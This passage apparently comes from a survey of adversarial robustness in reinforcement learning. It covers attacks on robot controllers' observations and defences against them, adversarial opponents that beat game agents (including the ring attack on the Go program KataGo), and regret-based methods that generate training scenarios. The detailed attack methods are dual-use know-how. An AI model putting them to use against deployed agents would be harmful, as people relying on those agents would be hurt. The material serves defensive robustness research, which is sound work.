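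Their defence, ATLA, uses the same minimax objective and alternating training as Pinto and colleagues' method, but its attacker chooses false observations from $B(s)$. Zhang and colleagues report that training converged reliably on their tasks. ATLA took 5 million training steps on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, compared with 2 million for ordinary PPO, and it needed a second set of networks for the attacker. ATLA relies on the attacker learning well enough to come close to the worst case.

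That assumption held up poorly on Ant, a four-legged robot whose attacker must choose 111 false readings at every step. Without memory or smoothing, the ATLA agent's worst return there was 33, compared with 2,511 for the smoothed agent. ATLA with both additions scored 3,765 and had the highest worst return on all four tasks. Smoothing makes the network less sensitive, while ATLA teaches the agent to avoid situations in which a small error would do a lot of harm, so it makes sense that they work better together.

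The researchers tested each agent against 100 to 200 learned attackers with different training settings. Because results vary a lot between training runs, they trained 21 agents with each method and reported the one with median robustness.

### A more efficient attacker

Five months later, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, showed that even these tests had been too easy. Their attack, PA-AD, divides the work between two parts. A "director", trained by reinforcement learning, decides which action $\hat a$ it wants the agent to take. An "actor", which needs no training, then uses the policy's gradients to look for the false observation that brings the agent closest to that action:

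$$\hat s=\arg\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\ \|\pi(\hat s)-\hat a\|^2$$

On Ant, the director chooses 8 numbers instead of 111. The reduction is much larger on Atari games, where the director chooses among at most 18 actions instead of designing a whole image. Sun and colleagues proved that the best director produces the best possible attack if the actor solves its part exactly. However, the attacker needs access to the policy's weights, which developers have when they test their own agents.

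In Pong, with pixel changes of at most 0.0002 on a scale from 0 to 1, PA-AD reduced an ordinary agent's score from 21 to −21, the lowest possible. The 2021 attacker, given the same amount of training, reduced it to 20. PA-AD also worked against agents that other researchers had trained to be robust. The smoothed Walker2d agent's score fell from 2,908 to 1,042, and the best ATLA agent's score on Ant fell from 3,765 to 220. The limits on the false observations were the same as before, so the improvement came only from a better search for attacks.

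PA-ATLA adds the new attacker, PA-AD, to ATLA's training loop. Its worst return was 2,248 on Walker2d and 2,986 on Ant. On Hopper, the PA-ATLA agent scored 2,521 under PA-AD but only 1,529 under the older learned attacker. Training against the generally stronger attack had left the agent more vulnerable to a weaker one, so a fair test needs both attacks.

### Estimating the worst case without an attacker

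Liang and colleagues wanted ATLA's attention to long-term consequences without the cost of a second agent. Their method, WocaR, trains a network to predict the return under the worst attack. The target for the prediction after action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\underline Q(s,a)=r+\gamma\min_{\hat a\in A(s')}\underline Q(s',\hat a)$$

Here $A(s')$ is the set of actions that an attacker could make the agent take in the next state. The program calculates this set from bounds on the policy's output. In the example of the two routes, a step towards the bomb gets a low value because the next false observation could make the agent reach it. Nie and colleagues later used a similar pessimistic prediction for errors in actions.

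The policy then learns to choose actions with high values on both the ordinary and the pessimistic prediction. WocaR also adds smoothing, with more weight on states where a mistake would do more harm. It learns from the episodes that ordinary training already collects, but it needs the extra network and, for robots, about 50 gradient steps to find each minimum. It assumes the network's predictions are accurate and the set $A(s')$ is not much larger than it should be.

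On Walker2d, Liang and colleagues report that WocaR's worst return was 20% higher than PA-ATLA's, with about half the training steps and time. The PA-ATLA agent hopped on one leg, which may mean it had overfitted to its attacker, while the WocaR agent lowered its body, as a person might on a moving bus.

### Certifying the return

WocaR's prediction would be a guaranteed minimum if it were exact, but a neural network only estimates it. CROP, a method from 2022, can prove a minimum with randomised smoothing, a technique from image recognition that is different from the smoothing penalty. The agent adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every observation before acting on it.

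The tester first runs this noisy agent many times without an attack and ranks the returns. Suppose an attacker can then shift each observation by a vector of length at most $\epsilon$. Over an episode of $H$ steps, it can shift the whole list of observations by at most $\epsilon\sqrt H$. If the noise is much larger than that, the noisy observations with and without the attack look statistically alike, so the returns cannot differ much either. More precisely, the return at percentile $p$ under attack is at least the return at percentile $q$ without one, where

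$$q=\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\epsilon\sqrt H}{\sigma}\right)$$

and $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of the bell curve.

With $\epsilon=0.01$, $H=100$ and $\sigma=0.1$, the last term is 1, and for the median ($p$ = 50%) the formula gives $q$ = 16%. So if 84% of the unattacked runs earn at least 1,500, no allowed attack can push the median return below 1,500, up to the statistical error in measuring the percentile. If the episode lasts 1,000 steps, $q$ drops to 0.08%, and the guaranteed median is close to the worst return seen in a thousand runs.

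Long episodes with many sensors make the problem severe. Changing each of Hopper's 11 readings by 0.075 shifts the observation by about 0.25, or about 7.9 over 1,000 steps. To keep the last term at 1, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 7.9. That is many times the normal spread of the readings, and no agent could walk with that much noise.

The certificate applies only to the agent with the added noise, in the environment where the tester measured its returns. It does not cover larger changes to the observations, pushes on the robot or a different floor. The simple argument above also holds only for attacks fixed in advance, so an attacker who reacts during the episode requires a further proof. Liang and colleagues add that work on these certificates is mostly about theory for trained policies, not ways of training better ones.

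### Learning from stored experience

ATLA and PA-ATLA can train only on fresh episodes, because an attacker trained on an agent's old behaviour may not work against its current behaviour. In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) found a way to use stored experience as well, building on SAC, an algorithm that reuses past steps many times.

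The attacker's expected return is the agent's with the sign reversed, so the network that predicts the agent's return can also guide the attacker. Their attacker picks each false observation with probability

$$\nu(\hat s\mid s)\ \propto\ p(\hat s\mid s)\,e^{-V(s,\hat s)/\alpha}$$

where $p$ is plain random noise within the limit and $V(s,\hat s)$ is the agent's expected return from the true state $s$ if it sees $\hat s$. With $\alpha=10$, an observation that lowers the return by 10 is 2.7 times as likely as one that does no harm. With $\alpha=1$, it is about 22,000 times as likely. In this way, $\alpha$ sets the attacker's strength anywhere between random noise and the worst case, and the attacker needs no episodes of its own.

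After 500,000 training steps on Hopper, one version of the method kept a return of 3,212 under the worst of eight attacks, while ATLA kept 1,806 after 10 million steps. But SAC with no defence kept 2,979, so most of the improvement on that task came from the choice of algorithm. HalfCheetah gives better evidence for the method itself, with worst returns of −51 for ordinary SAC, 2,026 for SAC with smoothing and 4,647 for the new method. On Walker2d, simple smoothing did slightly better than the best version of the new method, with 5,180 against 4,981.

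### Importance sampling and a tougher test

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, removed WocaR's extra network too. Their method, Advis, estimates the return under attack from ordinary training episodes:

$$\hat J=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N R(\tau_i)\prod_t\frac{\pi_{\text{worst}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

RADIAL uses the same worst-case probabilities $\pi_{\text{worst}}$ for PPO. The ratio corrects for the episodes having come from a different distribution, as in Uesato and colleagues' estimates of failure rates. Because the ratios multiply along the episode, the estimate accounts for attacks over many steps, which RADIAL's does not. It is still an approximation, because the bounds for different actions may come from different false observations that no attacker could show at once.

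Multiplying many ratios also makes the estimate unstable. If an attack makes each of 100 actions 10% less likely, the episode's weight is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 0.00003. Advis therefore works on short stretches of each episode and raises the attack limit gradually during training.

Andam and colleagues retrained the earlier defences under the same conditions and tested each against 2,328 learned attackers, compared with the 30 to 200 typically used in earlier studies. The attacker settings that worked best against one defence were seldom the best against another, so reusing a few settings can make an agent look more robust than it is. The table shows the return without an attack and under the strongest attacker, and the training time on HalfCheetah as a multiple of ordinary PPO's.

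| Defence | Hopper, no attack | Hopper, worst | Walker2d, no attack | Walker2d, worst | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | 3,555 | 1,129 | 6,129 | 401 | 1.9 |
| RADIAL | 3,487 | 859 | 3,114 | 543 | 2.0 |
| ATLA | 3,261 | 869 | 6,132 | 222 | 2.1 |
| PA-ATLA | 3,106 | 615 | 5,781 | 1,624 | 3.9 |
| WocaR | 3,317 | 596 | 6,403 | 185 | 2.1 |
| Advis | 2,600 | 1,569 | 4,627 | 2,155 | 1.4 |

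Advis has the best worst-case return on both tasks, but even its agents lose 40% of their return on Hopper and more than half on Walker2d. It also has the lowest return on Hopper without an attack.

The older methods' low scores need careful interpretation. Every method trained for 2 million steps, less than half as many as ATLA's designers used on these tasks, and ATLA ran without the memory or added smoothing that had helped it. WocaR comes last here on both tasks, yet in Nakanishi and colleagues' tests it had the best worst-case return of any PPO method on Walker2d, at 3,791. Andam and colleagues also chose each method's final settings using the same attackers as in the final test, so new attackers might do more damage.

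The ranking of Advis and smoothing depends on how much weight a developer gives to the very worst attackers. On Walker2d, Advis did better on average over the worst 1% or 2% of attackers, but smoothing did better over the worst 5%. A developer who expects a determined opponent would choose Advis, while one mainly worried about faulty sensors might prefer smoothing.

### Missing sensors and other changes

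All of these defences assume that the attacker makes small changes to the observation, which leaves out many things that happen to real sensors. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) tested agents trained with smoothing and RADIAL by altering the brightness, contrast or rotation of their input images, or by adding compression artefacts. Ordinary agents withstood these changes better than the agents trained to be robust. A slight rotation of the screen would hardly trouble a person, but it changes many pixels by far more than the limit used in training.

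Stahlhofen, Hermes and colleagues (2026), in *ADMISSABLE*, consider an attacker who disables a sensor. They argue that this may be a more likely threat to a robot than someone altering every reading by a tiny amount. The attacker picks a set $u$ of readings to hide for the whole episode, and the objective is

$$\max_\pi\min_u\ V_u^\pi(s_0)$$

where $V_u^\pi(s_0)$ is the expected return from the starting state with those readings hidden. The agent receives a zero in place of each hidden reading, along with a signal that the reading is missing. This makes its task easier in one respect than coping with false readings, because it knows which ones to ignore.

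In the experiments, the attacker hides one reading per episode. Every 5,000 steps, the program measures the agent's return with each reading hidden in turn, then more often hides the readings whose absence lowers the return most. If the return is 1,000 without one reading and 3,000 without another, the program hides the first three times as often. Always hiding the single worst reading could make training unstable and lead the agent to forget how to cope without the others.

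Across five training runs per task on Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, agents trained this way earned a higher return without the reading whose loss hurt most than agents trained with readings hidden uniformly at random. The difference was largest on Ant, which has 105 readings in this version, so random training rarely hides any particular one. The randomly trained Ant agent still failed badly without its most important reading, and an average over all the missing readings could easily have hidden that failure.

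If only one reading is missing, the tester can try every case and doesn't need a learned attacker. Trying every case soon becomes impractical as more readings go missing, since there are 187,460 ways to hide three of Ant's 105 readings. Stahlhofen and colleagues leave such cases for future work.

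## Retraining game-playing agents against hostile opponents, from 2020

An opponent in a game can influence what an agent observes just by making legal moves, without the access to the agent's inputs that an attacker needs to falsify its sensor readings. Researchers have trained opponents to exploit this, retrained the agents that lost to them, and then attacked the retrained agents.

### Attacking a frozen defender

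In *Adversarial Policies* (2019, presented at a conference in 2020), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked simulated robots that competed in penalty shootouts, sumo wrestling and a blocking game. The robots had learned by self-play, each training against randomly chosen older versions of its opponent. The researchers froze one robot's policy and used PPO to train a new opponent against it.

As with the learned attacks on observations, the frozen defender is part of the attacker's environment, so the attacker does not need access to the defender's weights. The attacker receives a reward at the end of each episode, positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw.

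The attackers trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the defenders' 680 to 1,360 million. In the blocking game, You Shall Not Pass, one humanoid tries to run past another to a finish line. A normal blocker won 47% of episodes, while the attacker won 86% without standing up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner. The runner then did worse against the normal blocker, losing 78% of episodes, but beat the attacker in 99%. So the attacker had been winning by affecting what the runner saw. Blockers that moved randomly or lay still won less than 1% of episodes, so strange behaviour alone was not enough to beat the runner.

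The attack was less effective in sumo, where a wrestler that falls loses immediately. The attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One defender fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of episodes, but against two others the attacker won only 62% and 45% of episodes, less often than normal opponents did. The attacker did poorly against four-legged wrestlers. Gleave and colleagues suggest this is because it controlled fewer of the numbers that the defender observed, 15 instead of 24, although a four-legged robot is also harder to topple.

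### Retraining the runner

The obvious defence is to train the runner against the attacker. Gleave and colleagues found that this cut the attacker's win rate to around 10%, but the runner lost its ability to play against the normal blocker. A runner trained against both opponents kept more of that ability, though the normal blocker still won 57% of episodes.

Gleave and colleagues then trained new attackers against the two retrained runners. The new attackers won at least as often as the first attacker had, and they also beat the original runner. They now won by lying on the ground and tripping the runner. The researchers saw some hope in this, because an attacker that could no longer win by confusing the runner had to make contact with it.

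A follow-up project repeatedly alternated between training the runner and training attackers in the same game. With only one attacker and no normal blocker, the advantage kept switching between the two sides. Using the normal blocker in half the episodes made training more stable, but new attackers kept appearing, including one that did the splits. Giving each side longer to train before switching did not make the runner more robust. Training against five attackers and the normal blocker went badly, perhaps because the runner's small network could not learn to handle six opponents.

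The project also found loops, in which one attacker beat a runner that beat a second attacker, and so on back to the first. The lowest win rate in the reported loops was only about 54%, so they are modest evidence of cycling.

### Rock-paper-scissors and populations

Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest example of how alternating training can get stuck in a cycle. If the first attacker always plays rock, the defender learns to play paper, the next attacker plays scissors, and the defender switches to rock. Each defender wins every game against the attacker it trained on and loses every game to the next one.

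Exploitability measures this weakness:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi)=\max_{\alpha}u(\alpha,\pi)-v$$

where $u(\alpha,\pi)$ is the average payoff of attacker $\alpha$ against policy $\pi$, and $v$ is the attacker's payoff when both sides play perfectly. If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, then $v=0$ in rock-paper-scissors. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1. Playing rock and paper half the time each has an exploitability of 0.5, because an attacker who always plays paper wins half the games and draws the rest. Playing all three equally often brings it down to 0. In a large game, the best attacker anyone has trained gives only a lower bound.

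Population training keeps old opponents in use. One version, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), keeps a collection of policies for each side and repeats three steps:

1. Play the policies against each other and calculate an equilibrium, a mix of policies for each side from which neither can gain by switching.
2. Train a new policy for each side against the other side's mix.
3. Add the new policies to the collections.

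If both collections start with only rock, the first new policy is paper. Paper beats rock, so the equilibrium is to always play paper, and the next new policy is scissors. With all three available, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and no policy can beat that mix.

This works quickly because there are only three pure strategies. In a complicated game, the collection contains a tiny share of the possible strategies, and the quality of each new policy depends on its training. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a new attacker against the frozen policies produced by several methods. Policies from PSRO and from league training, another population method, were generally less exploitable than one trained without a learning opponent. Yet the new attacker eventually won more than half its games against all of them. *GPT-Red* (2026) extends the use of varied opponents to language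 models by training an attacker against a diverse collection of defenders.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

The simulated wrestlers were clumsy by human standards, so their weaknesses might have reflected only a lack of skill. Wang, Gleave and colleagues therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022).

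In Go, players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a connected group by filling every empty point next to it. The Go program KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search explores how the game might continue. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of search steps the program takes before each move.

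The attacker started with a randomly initialised network and played against frozen versions of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. It also searched ahead, using KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query that network on any position but could not see its weights. The attacker trained first against early versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones, and then against KataGo with more search, because it would have learned very little from losing every game to a superhuman player.

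The first attack tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's training. A simple rule about when KataGo could pass stopped the attack completely. When the researchers trained the attacker again, this time against the patched program, they found a much more serious weakness.

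The new attacker lets KataGo build a large ring-shaped group around a small group of the attacker's stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the small group in time, but it doesn't detect the threat. For most of the game, its network predicts a win with over 99% confidence, often until one move before the capture.

| KataGo's search per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
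|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, so searching more is not a practical defence. The last two rows are less precise than the others, because 50 games give a margin of error of roughly 10 to 15 percentage points either way.

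The attacker beats KataGo but loses to amateur Go players, who would themselves lose to KataGo. Some researchers had expected such loops to become rare among highly skilled players. KataGo's self-play had evidently not converged to an unexploitable policy, although idealised forms of self-play do.

People can use the weakness too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, studied the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games on a public server, without computer help. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, which would normally make a human professional almost certain to win. The attack still takes considerable skill. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes Pelrine as a strong amateur, roughly comparable to an international master in chess.

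Other players have used ring attacks against several leading Go programs besides KataGo. Without further training, the attacker trained against KataGo won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but they are high for a player that loses to amateurs and whose search still predicted KataGo's replies instead of its actual opponent's.

### Hand-built training positions

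In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions partway through a ring attack. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a version using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new versions, and it won 47% of games against KataGo using 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether more training of this kind, or a different defence, would do better. Go looked like a favourable case because KataGo is far better than any human, an attacker can make only legal moves, and in a game with one winner, playing well against hostile opponents need not conflict with playing well in general. The ring attack was also a clear target, since people can easily explain to a beginner how to avoid it.

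By December 2023, KataGo no longer lost to the original attacker, but an updated attacker won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. A third attacker, trained from an early version of the original that had not yet learned to use rings, found a different weakness. It got KataGo to give away two stones and then be unable to recapture because of a rule against repeating earlier positions. This "gift" attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but was much less effective against deeper search.

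Wu added examples of both attacks to the training. By May 2024, the updated ring attacker's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker lost all 200 test games. The researchers then trained an older ring attacker for the equivalent of another 293 days on one V100 graphics processor. It used a larger ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues also trained KataGo and an attacker in turn over nine rounds. In each round, KataGo first played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against the new version of KataGo. Unlike Wu's method, this did not need a person to choose positions.

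Over the nine rounds, retraining KataGo took 282 GPU-days, far less than the 5,114 used to train the attackers. After each round, KataGo beat the attacker it had just trained against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. But the last attacker, which KataGo had not trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

To check that this was not specific to a long-running pair of opponents, the researchers trained a separate attacker with no access to the intermediate defenders. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Another separate attacker won 91% and 5% respectively. The defence had made attacks harder, at least against a program that searches deeply. It also seems to have weakened KataGo in ordinary play, since the version from before the arms race won 66% of games against the final one.

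The table compares earlier attackers with the newest ring attacker for each defence. Both compute columns are in GPU-days, and an attacker's total includes the compute used to train the attacker it started from.

| Defence | Earlier attacker's win rate | New attacker's win rate | Defender's compute | New attacker's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 | 0% | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 | 33,482 | 4,476 |
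| Hand-built positions, May 2024 | 3% at 4,096 visits | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 | 41,511 | 3,671 |
| Nine rounds | under 5% at 256 visits | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 | 28,296 | 7,337 |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits | 563 | 2,632 |

An attacker could always win about half its games by using as much training compute as the defender and becoming an equally good player. In the first three rows, the new attackers had comparable success with 9% to 26% of the defender's compute by provoking mistakes that an ordinary amateur would avoid.

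A failed attack was also poor evidence of safety. The attacker from round nine beat every defender from rounds five, six and eight, though those defenders had looked robust because the attackers in their own rounds did badly. An attacker's progress was also hard to predict. The original ring attacker improved little for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked, so a tester who stopped early would have missed it.

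### Changing the network

KataGo and the other vulnerable programs probably all used convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Wu suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, which might fail for large rings. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It learned from its own games and won two of three games against professionals.

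The original ring attacker, which had never played this program, beat it in 2.5% of games. After about 410 GPU-days of further training, a new attacker won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The weakness can therefore occur without convolution, although a different or much larger network might still avoid it.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers, and the average probability of a successful ring attack fell from 70.44% to 23.91%. This mixed design looked better, but in a less demanding test that used games from the existing attacker. The hand-built positions and the nine rounds of retraining also stopped existing attackers, so the result does not show how the mixed network would do against a new one.

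KataGo began switching its main training run to transformers in August 2026, after larger convolutional networks had already replaced the ones that Tseng and colleagues attacked. Its public updates describe the transformers as stronger and more efficient but report no tests against newly trained attackers. The new networks may resist ring attacks better, but greater strength in ordinary games is weak evidence of that.

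### Why the defences failed

One explanation is that the arms race was too short. Each fixed attack took little compute to defend against, and the separate attackers struggled once the final defender searched deeply, so more rounds might have helped. But Wu's training had run for well over a year by May 2024, and 293 more GPU-days were enough to make the attack work again. Several of the nine rounds also used weak attackers from which KataGo probably learned little.

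Each new version of KataGo generally beat all the earlier attackers, and its training data still included games from all the earlier rounds. The attackers kept finding new kinds of ring instead of returning to old ones, so KataGo was not simply cycling through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. Keeping a population of past opponents prevents forgetting, but forgetting was not the main problem here.

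Too little variety among the attackers is a better explanation. All nine used rings, and each started from the one before. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu points out that rings vary enormously, for instance in size, how solidly their stones connect and whether the group inside is safe. Rings are rare in self-play, so the network has many separate flaws in handling them. An attacker usually finds one or two of these flaws, and once it is winning, further training does little to push it towards others.

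A person who understands one ring attack can usually defend against the others, but KataGo had to relearn the defence for each variant, which suggests a flaw in what the network learned. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that were identical except for one stone that completed the ring. The network's internal activity differed mainly in a few channels of one layer, and adversarial training changed those channels in a similar way. The retraining apparently changed how the network processed rings, but not well enough to cover new variants.

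The gift attack probably has a different cause. Wu explains that the shape involved is common and usually harmless, and that the rule against repetition almost never affects which move is best. The network's predictions in these positions did not change when the rule changed, so it had probably learned a good general pattern but not the exception to it.

Too little variety in the training examples and poor generalisation are both well-supported explanations, but they are hard to separate because a network that generalises badly needs more varied examples. A useful test would be to train KataGo on many kinds of ring and hold others back for the final attack.

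Finding a wider variety of attacks requires more efficient methods, since finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them in the nine-round experiment. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for varied game situations that expose an agent's mistakes, without training an attacker. Tseng and colleagues also suggest PSRO, which might discover strategies such as the ring attack during training, and defences that keep updating the program while people try to attack it. With these updates, an attacker who practised against a fixed copy could no longer expect the real opponent to play the same way.

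## Turning found failures into training scenarios, 2020–2026

KataGo's developer chose ring positions by hand and started some of the program's practice games from them. Since 2020, researchers have automated this kind of work for agents that solve mazes, control robots and drive cars.

The simplest way to use a failure is to add its scenario to the training mix. Trainers can also replay hard scenarios more often than easy ones, or train the agent on many slight variants of a hard scenario so that it can't just memorise one. If the simulator can save its state, they can restart the agent shortly before a failure and let it try something else.

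All of these methods need a rule for choosing scenarios, because training time is limited. Uesato and colleagues used a failure predictor to pick the starting conditions from which an agent was most likely to fail. This rule works well for finding failures but can be a poor way to choose training scenarios.

### Why regret is a better guide than failure

A maze builder that earns a reward whenever an agent fails has an easy solution, which is to wall off the goal. The agent then earns nothing whatever it does, so it has nothing to learn from. Regret avoids this by comparing the agent with the best that any policy could do in the same maze:

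$$\text{regret}(\pi,\theta)=\max_{\pi'}J(\pi',\theta)-J(\pi,\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is a level (one configuration of the environment, such as a maze layout), and $J(\pi,\theta)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in that level.

Suppose reaching the goal earns a return of 1. In the walled-off maze, the best possible return is 0 and the agent gets 0, so its regret is 0. In a solvable maze where the agent gets 0.2, its regret is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. An attacker that minimises return builds the first maze, while one that maximises regret builds the second.

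Regret also gives training a more useful goal. If one level is unsolvable, every policy in this example has a worst-case return of 0, so the minimax objective scores a good policy the same as a useless one. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) proved that minimising the worst-case regret selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that such a policy exists and that successes earn clearly more than failures. Suppose successes earn between 0.8 and 1 and failures between 0 and 0.1. A policy that succeeds in every solvable level then never has a regret above 0.2, while a policy that fails in one of them has a regret of at least 0.7 there.

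Regret can still mislead a trainer by staying high on levels where the agent has nothing left to learn. Suppose the goal is behind one of two identical doors and the agent may open only one. Some policy would pick the right door, so the best return is 1, but the agent can only guess, so its expected regret stays at 0.5. A trainer that selects levels by regret will keep choosing this one.

### A second agent to estimate regret

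Working out the best possible return is often as hard as solving the level. PAIRED, the method that Dennis and colleagues proposed, estimates it with a second agent. An attacker builds each level, and two agents play it several times. The protagonist is the agent that the researchers want to make robust, and the antagonist is on the attacker's side. The estimate is

$$\text{regret}\approx\max_{\tau_A}R(\tau_A)-\mathbb{E}_{\tau_P}[R(\tau_P)]$$

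or the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. The attacker and the antagonist learn to raise this number, and the protagonist learns to lower it.

If the attacker walls off the goal, both agents get a reward of 0, and so does the attacker. The attacker gets the most reward from levels that the antagonist solves and the protagonist doesn't. When quicker solutions earn more reward, the antagonist does best in easy levels, so the attacker gets the most reward for building the easiest level that still defeats the protagonist, and the levels become harder as the protagonist improves.

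Dennis and colleagues trained agents in small mazes and tested them in new ones that people had designed. In one called Labyrinth, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained against an attacker that minimised their return and 0% for agents trained in random mazes. In another maze, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 18% of trials and the other two groups never did. Each figure comes from only 50 trials, 10 for each of five trained agents.

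In another experiment, the attacker applied torque to the Hopper robot's joints, and its maximum strength was raised during training until it matched the robot's. At full strength, an attacker trained to minimise the robot's return drove that return to zero for the rest of training. The PAIRED attacker kept the task feasible, and the robot trained against it coped better with changes in mass and friction. In 2017, Pinto and colleagues had kept the attacker from becoming too strong by choosing a force limit in advance.

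The accuracy of PAIRED's estimate depends on the antagonist's skill. A solvable maze that defeats both agents scores 0, the same as an unsolvable one. The attacker is also hard to train, because it must place every wall before it receives a reward. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) identifies this difficulty as the main weakness of such methods.

### Replaying and editing levels

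Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, did without an attacker. Their program draws levels at random, records how the agent does, and returns more often to levels where it seems to have most left to learn. Each level's score depends on how far events differed from the agent's own predictions:

$$S=\frac1T\sum_{t}\Big|\sum_{k\geq t}(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\delta_k\Big|,\qquad \delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

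$V(s)$ is the return that the agent's network predicts from state $s$, so $\delta_t$ is the prediction error at step $t$. $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later errors, and $T$ is the episode length.

The network's prediction errors are largest in levels that the agent solves only some of the time. The errors are small in levels that the agent always solves or has no chance of solving, because the network correctly predicts the outcome.

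The program ranks the levels by score and replays them in proportion to 1/rank, or a power of it. With three levels and plain 1/rank, the levels get 55%, 27% and 18% of the replays. Always replaying the top level tended to work worse. The program also gives extra weight to levels it has not replayed for a long time, because their scores come from an older version of the agent.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on 16 simple video games whose levels a program generates. Agents trained on 200 levels of each game and then played new ones. Replay significantly improved results on 10 of the games compared with choosing training levels uniformly.

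This version had no guarantee of robustness. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) extended PAIRED's theory to replay and modified the method to provide one. In the modified method, the agent learns only from levels chosen for replay, and plays new random levels only so that the program can score them. If training reaches an equilibrium, the agent's policy minimises worst-case regret.

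The random generator remains a limitation. It seldom produces a long, winding maze, and the chance of a useful level falls as the number of possible layouts grows. ACCEL, the method in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, therefore edits levels that have already proved useful. It runs the following loop:

1. Replay a high-scoring level and train the agent on it.
2. Make a few random edits, such as adding a wall or moving the goal.
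3. Run the agent on the edited level without training it.
4. Keep the edited level if its estimated regret is high.

ACCEL estimates regret with the formula above, but counts only errors where the result was better than predicted. Such an error shows that the agent can do better in the level than it usually does. But a solvable level that the agent has never solved produces no such errors, so its estimated regret can be close to 0 when its true regret is 1. ACCEL reaches these levels gradually through small edits, assuming that each edit changes the regret only slightly.

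In mazes, ACCEL starts with empty rooms. The researchers tested its trained agents in much larger mazes, on a grid of 51 by 51 squares. The agents reached the goal in 53% of episodes, compared with 25% for replay without editing, and agents from the other methods failed. The successful agents roughly followed the left-hand wall, which works in any maze of this type. In a separate comparison, editing helped both in mazes and for a two-legged walker, and starting with simple levels mattered more for the walker.

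*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) still uses replay, choosing training levels by the same mix of rank and time since last use.

### Varied weaknesses in a football policy

The same ideas can be used to diagnose an agent that has finished training. In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) tested TiZero, a policy that had trained for 45 days to play simulated eleven-a-side football. Their method, MADRID, searches for many different situations in which TiZero has high regret.

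A situation consists of the starting positions of the ball and 20 players. MADRID divides the pitch into 160 areas and stores the worst situation found with the ball in each area, so situations that expose one weakness near a goal can't fill the collection. At each step, it picks a stored situation, shifts the players and the ball slightly at random, and keeps the result if its estimated regret is higher than that of the situation it would replace.

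Nobody knows the best way to play football from a given position, so MADRID compares TiZero with 51 reference policies, made up of 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple built-in bots:

$$\text{regret}\geq V(\text{reference},\text{TiZero})-V(\text{TiZero},\text{TiZero})$$

$V(A,B)$ is the expected result for team $A$ against team $B$, with 1 for scoring first, −1 for conceding first and 0 for no goal. If an easy bot scores from a position where TiZero doesn't, TiZero could have done better. The true regret may be larger, because a better policy than the bot's may exist. Each estimate averages only four matches, so some high values will be due to luck. A developer should replay a situation several more times before training on it.

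The search found positions where TiZero attacked badly near the opponent's goal, misjudged the offside rule, or scored own goals. Samvelyan and colleagues used these positions for diagnosis and did not retrain TiZero.

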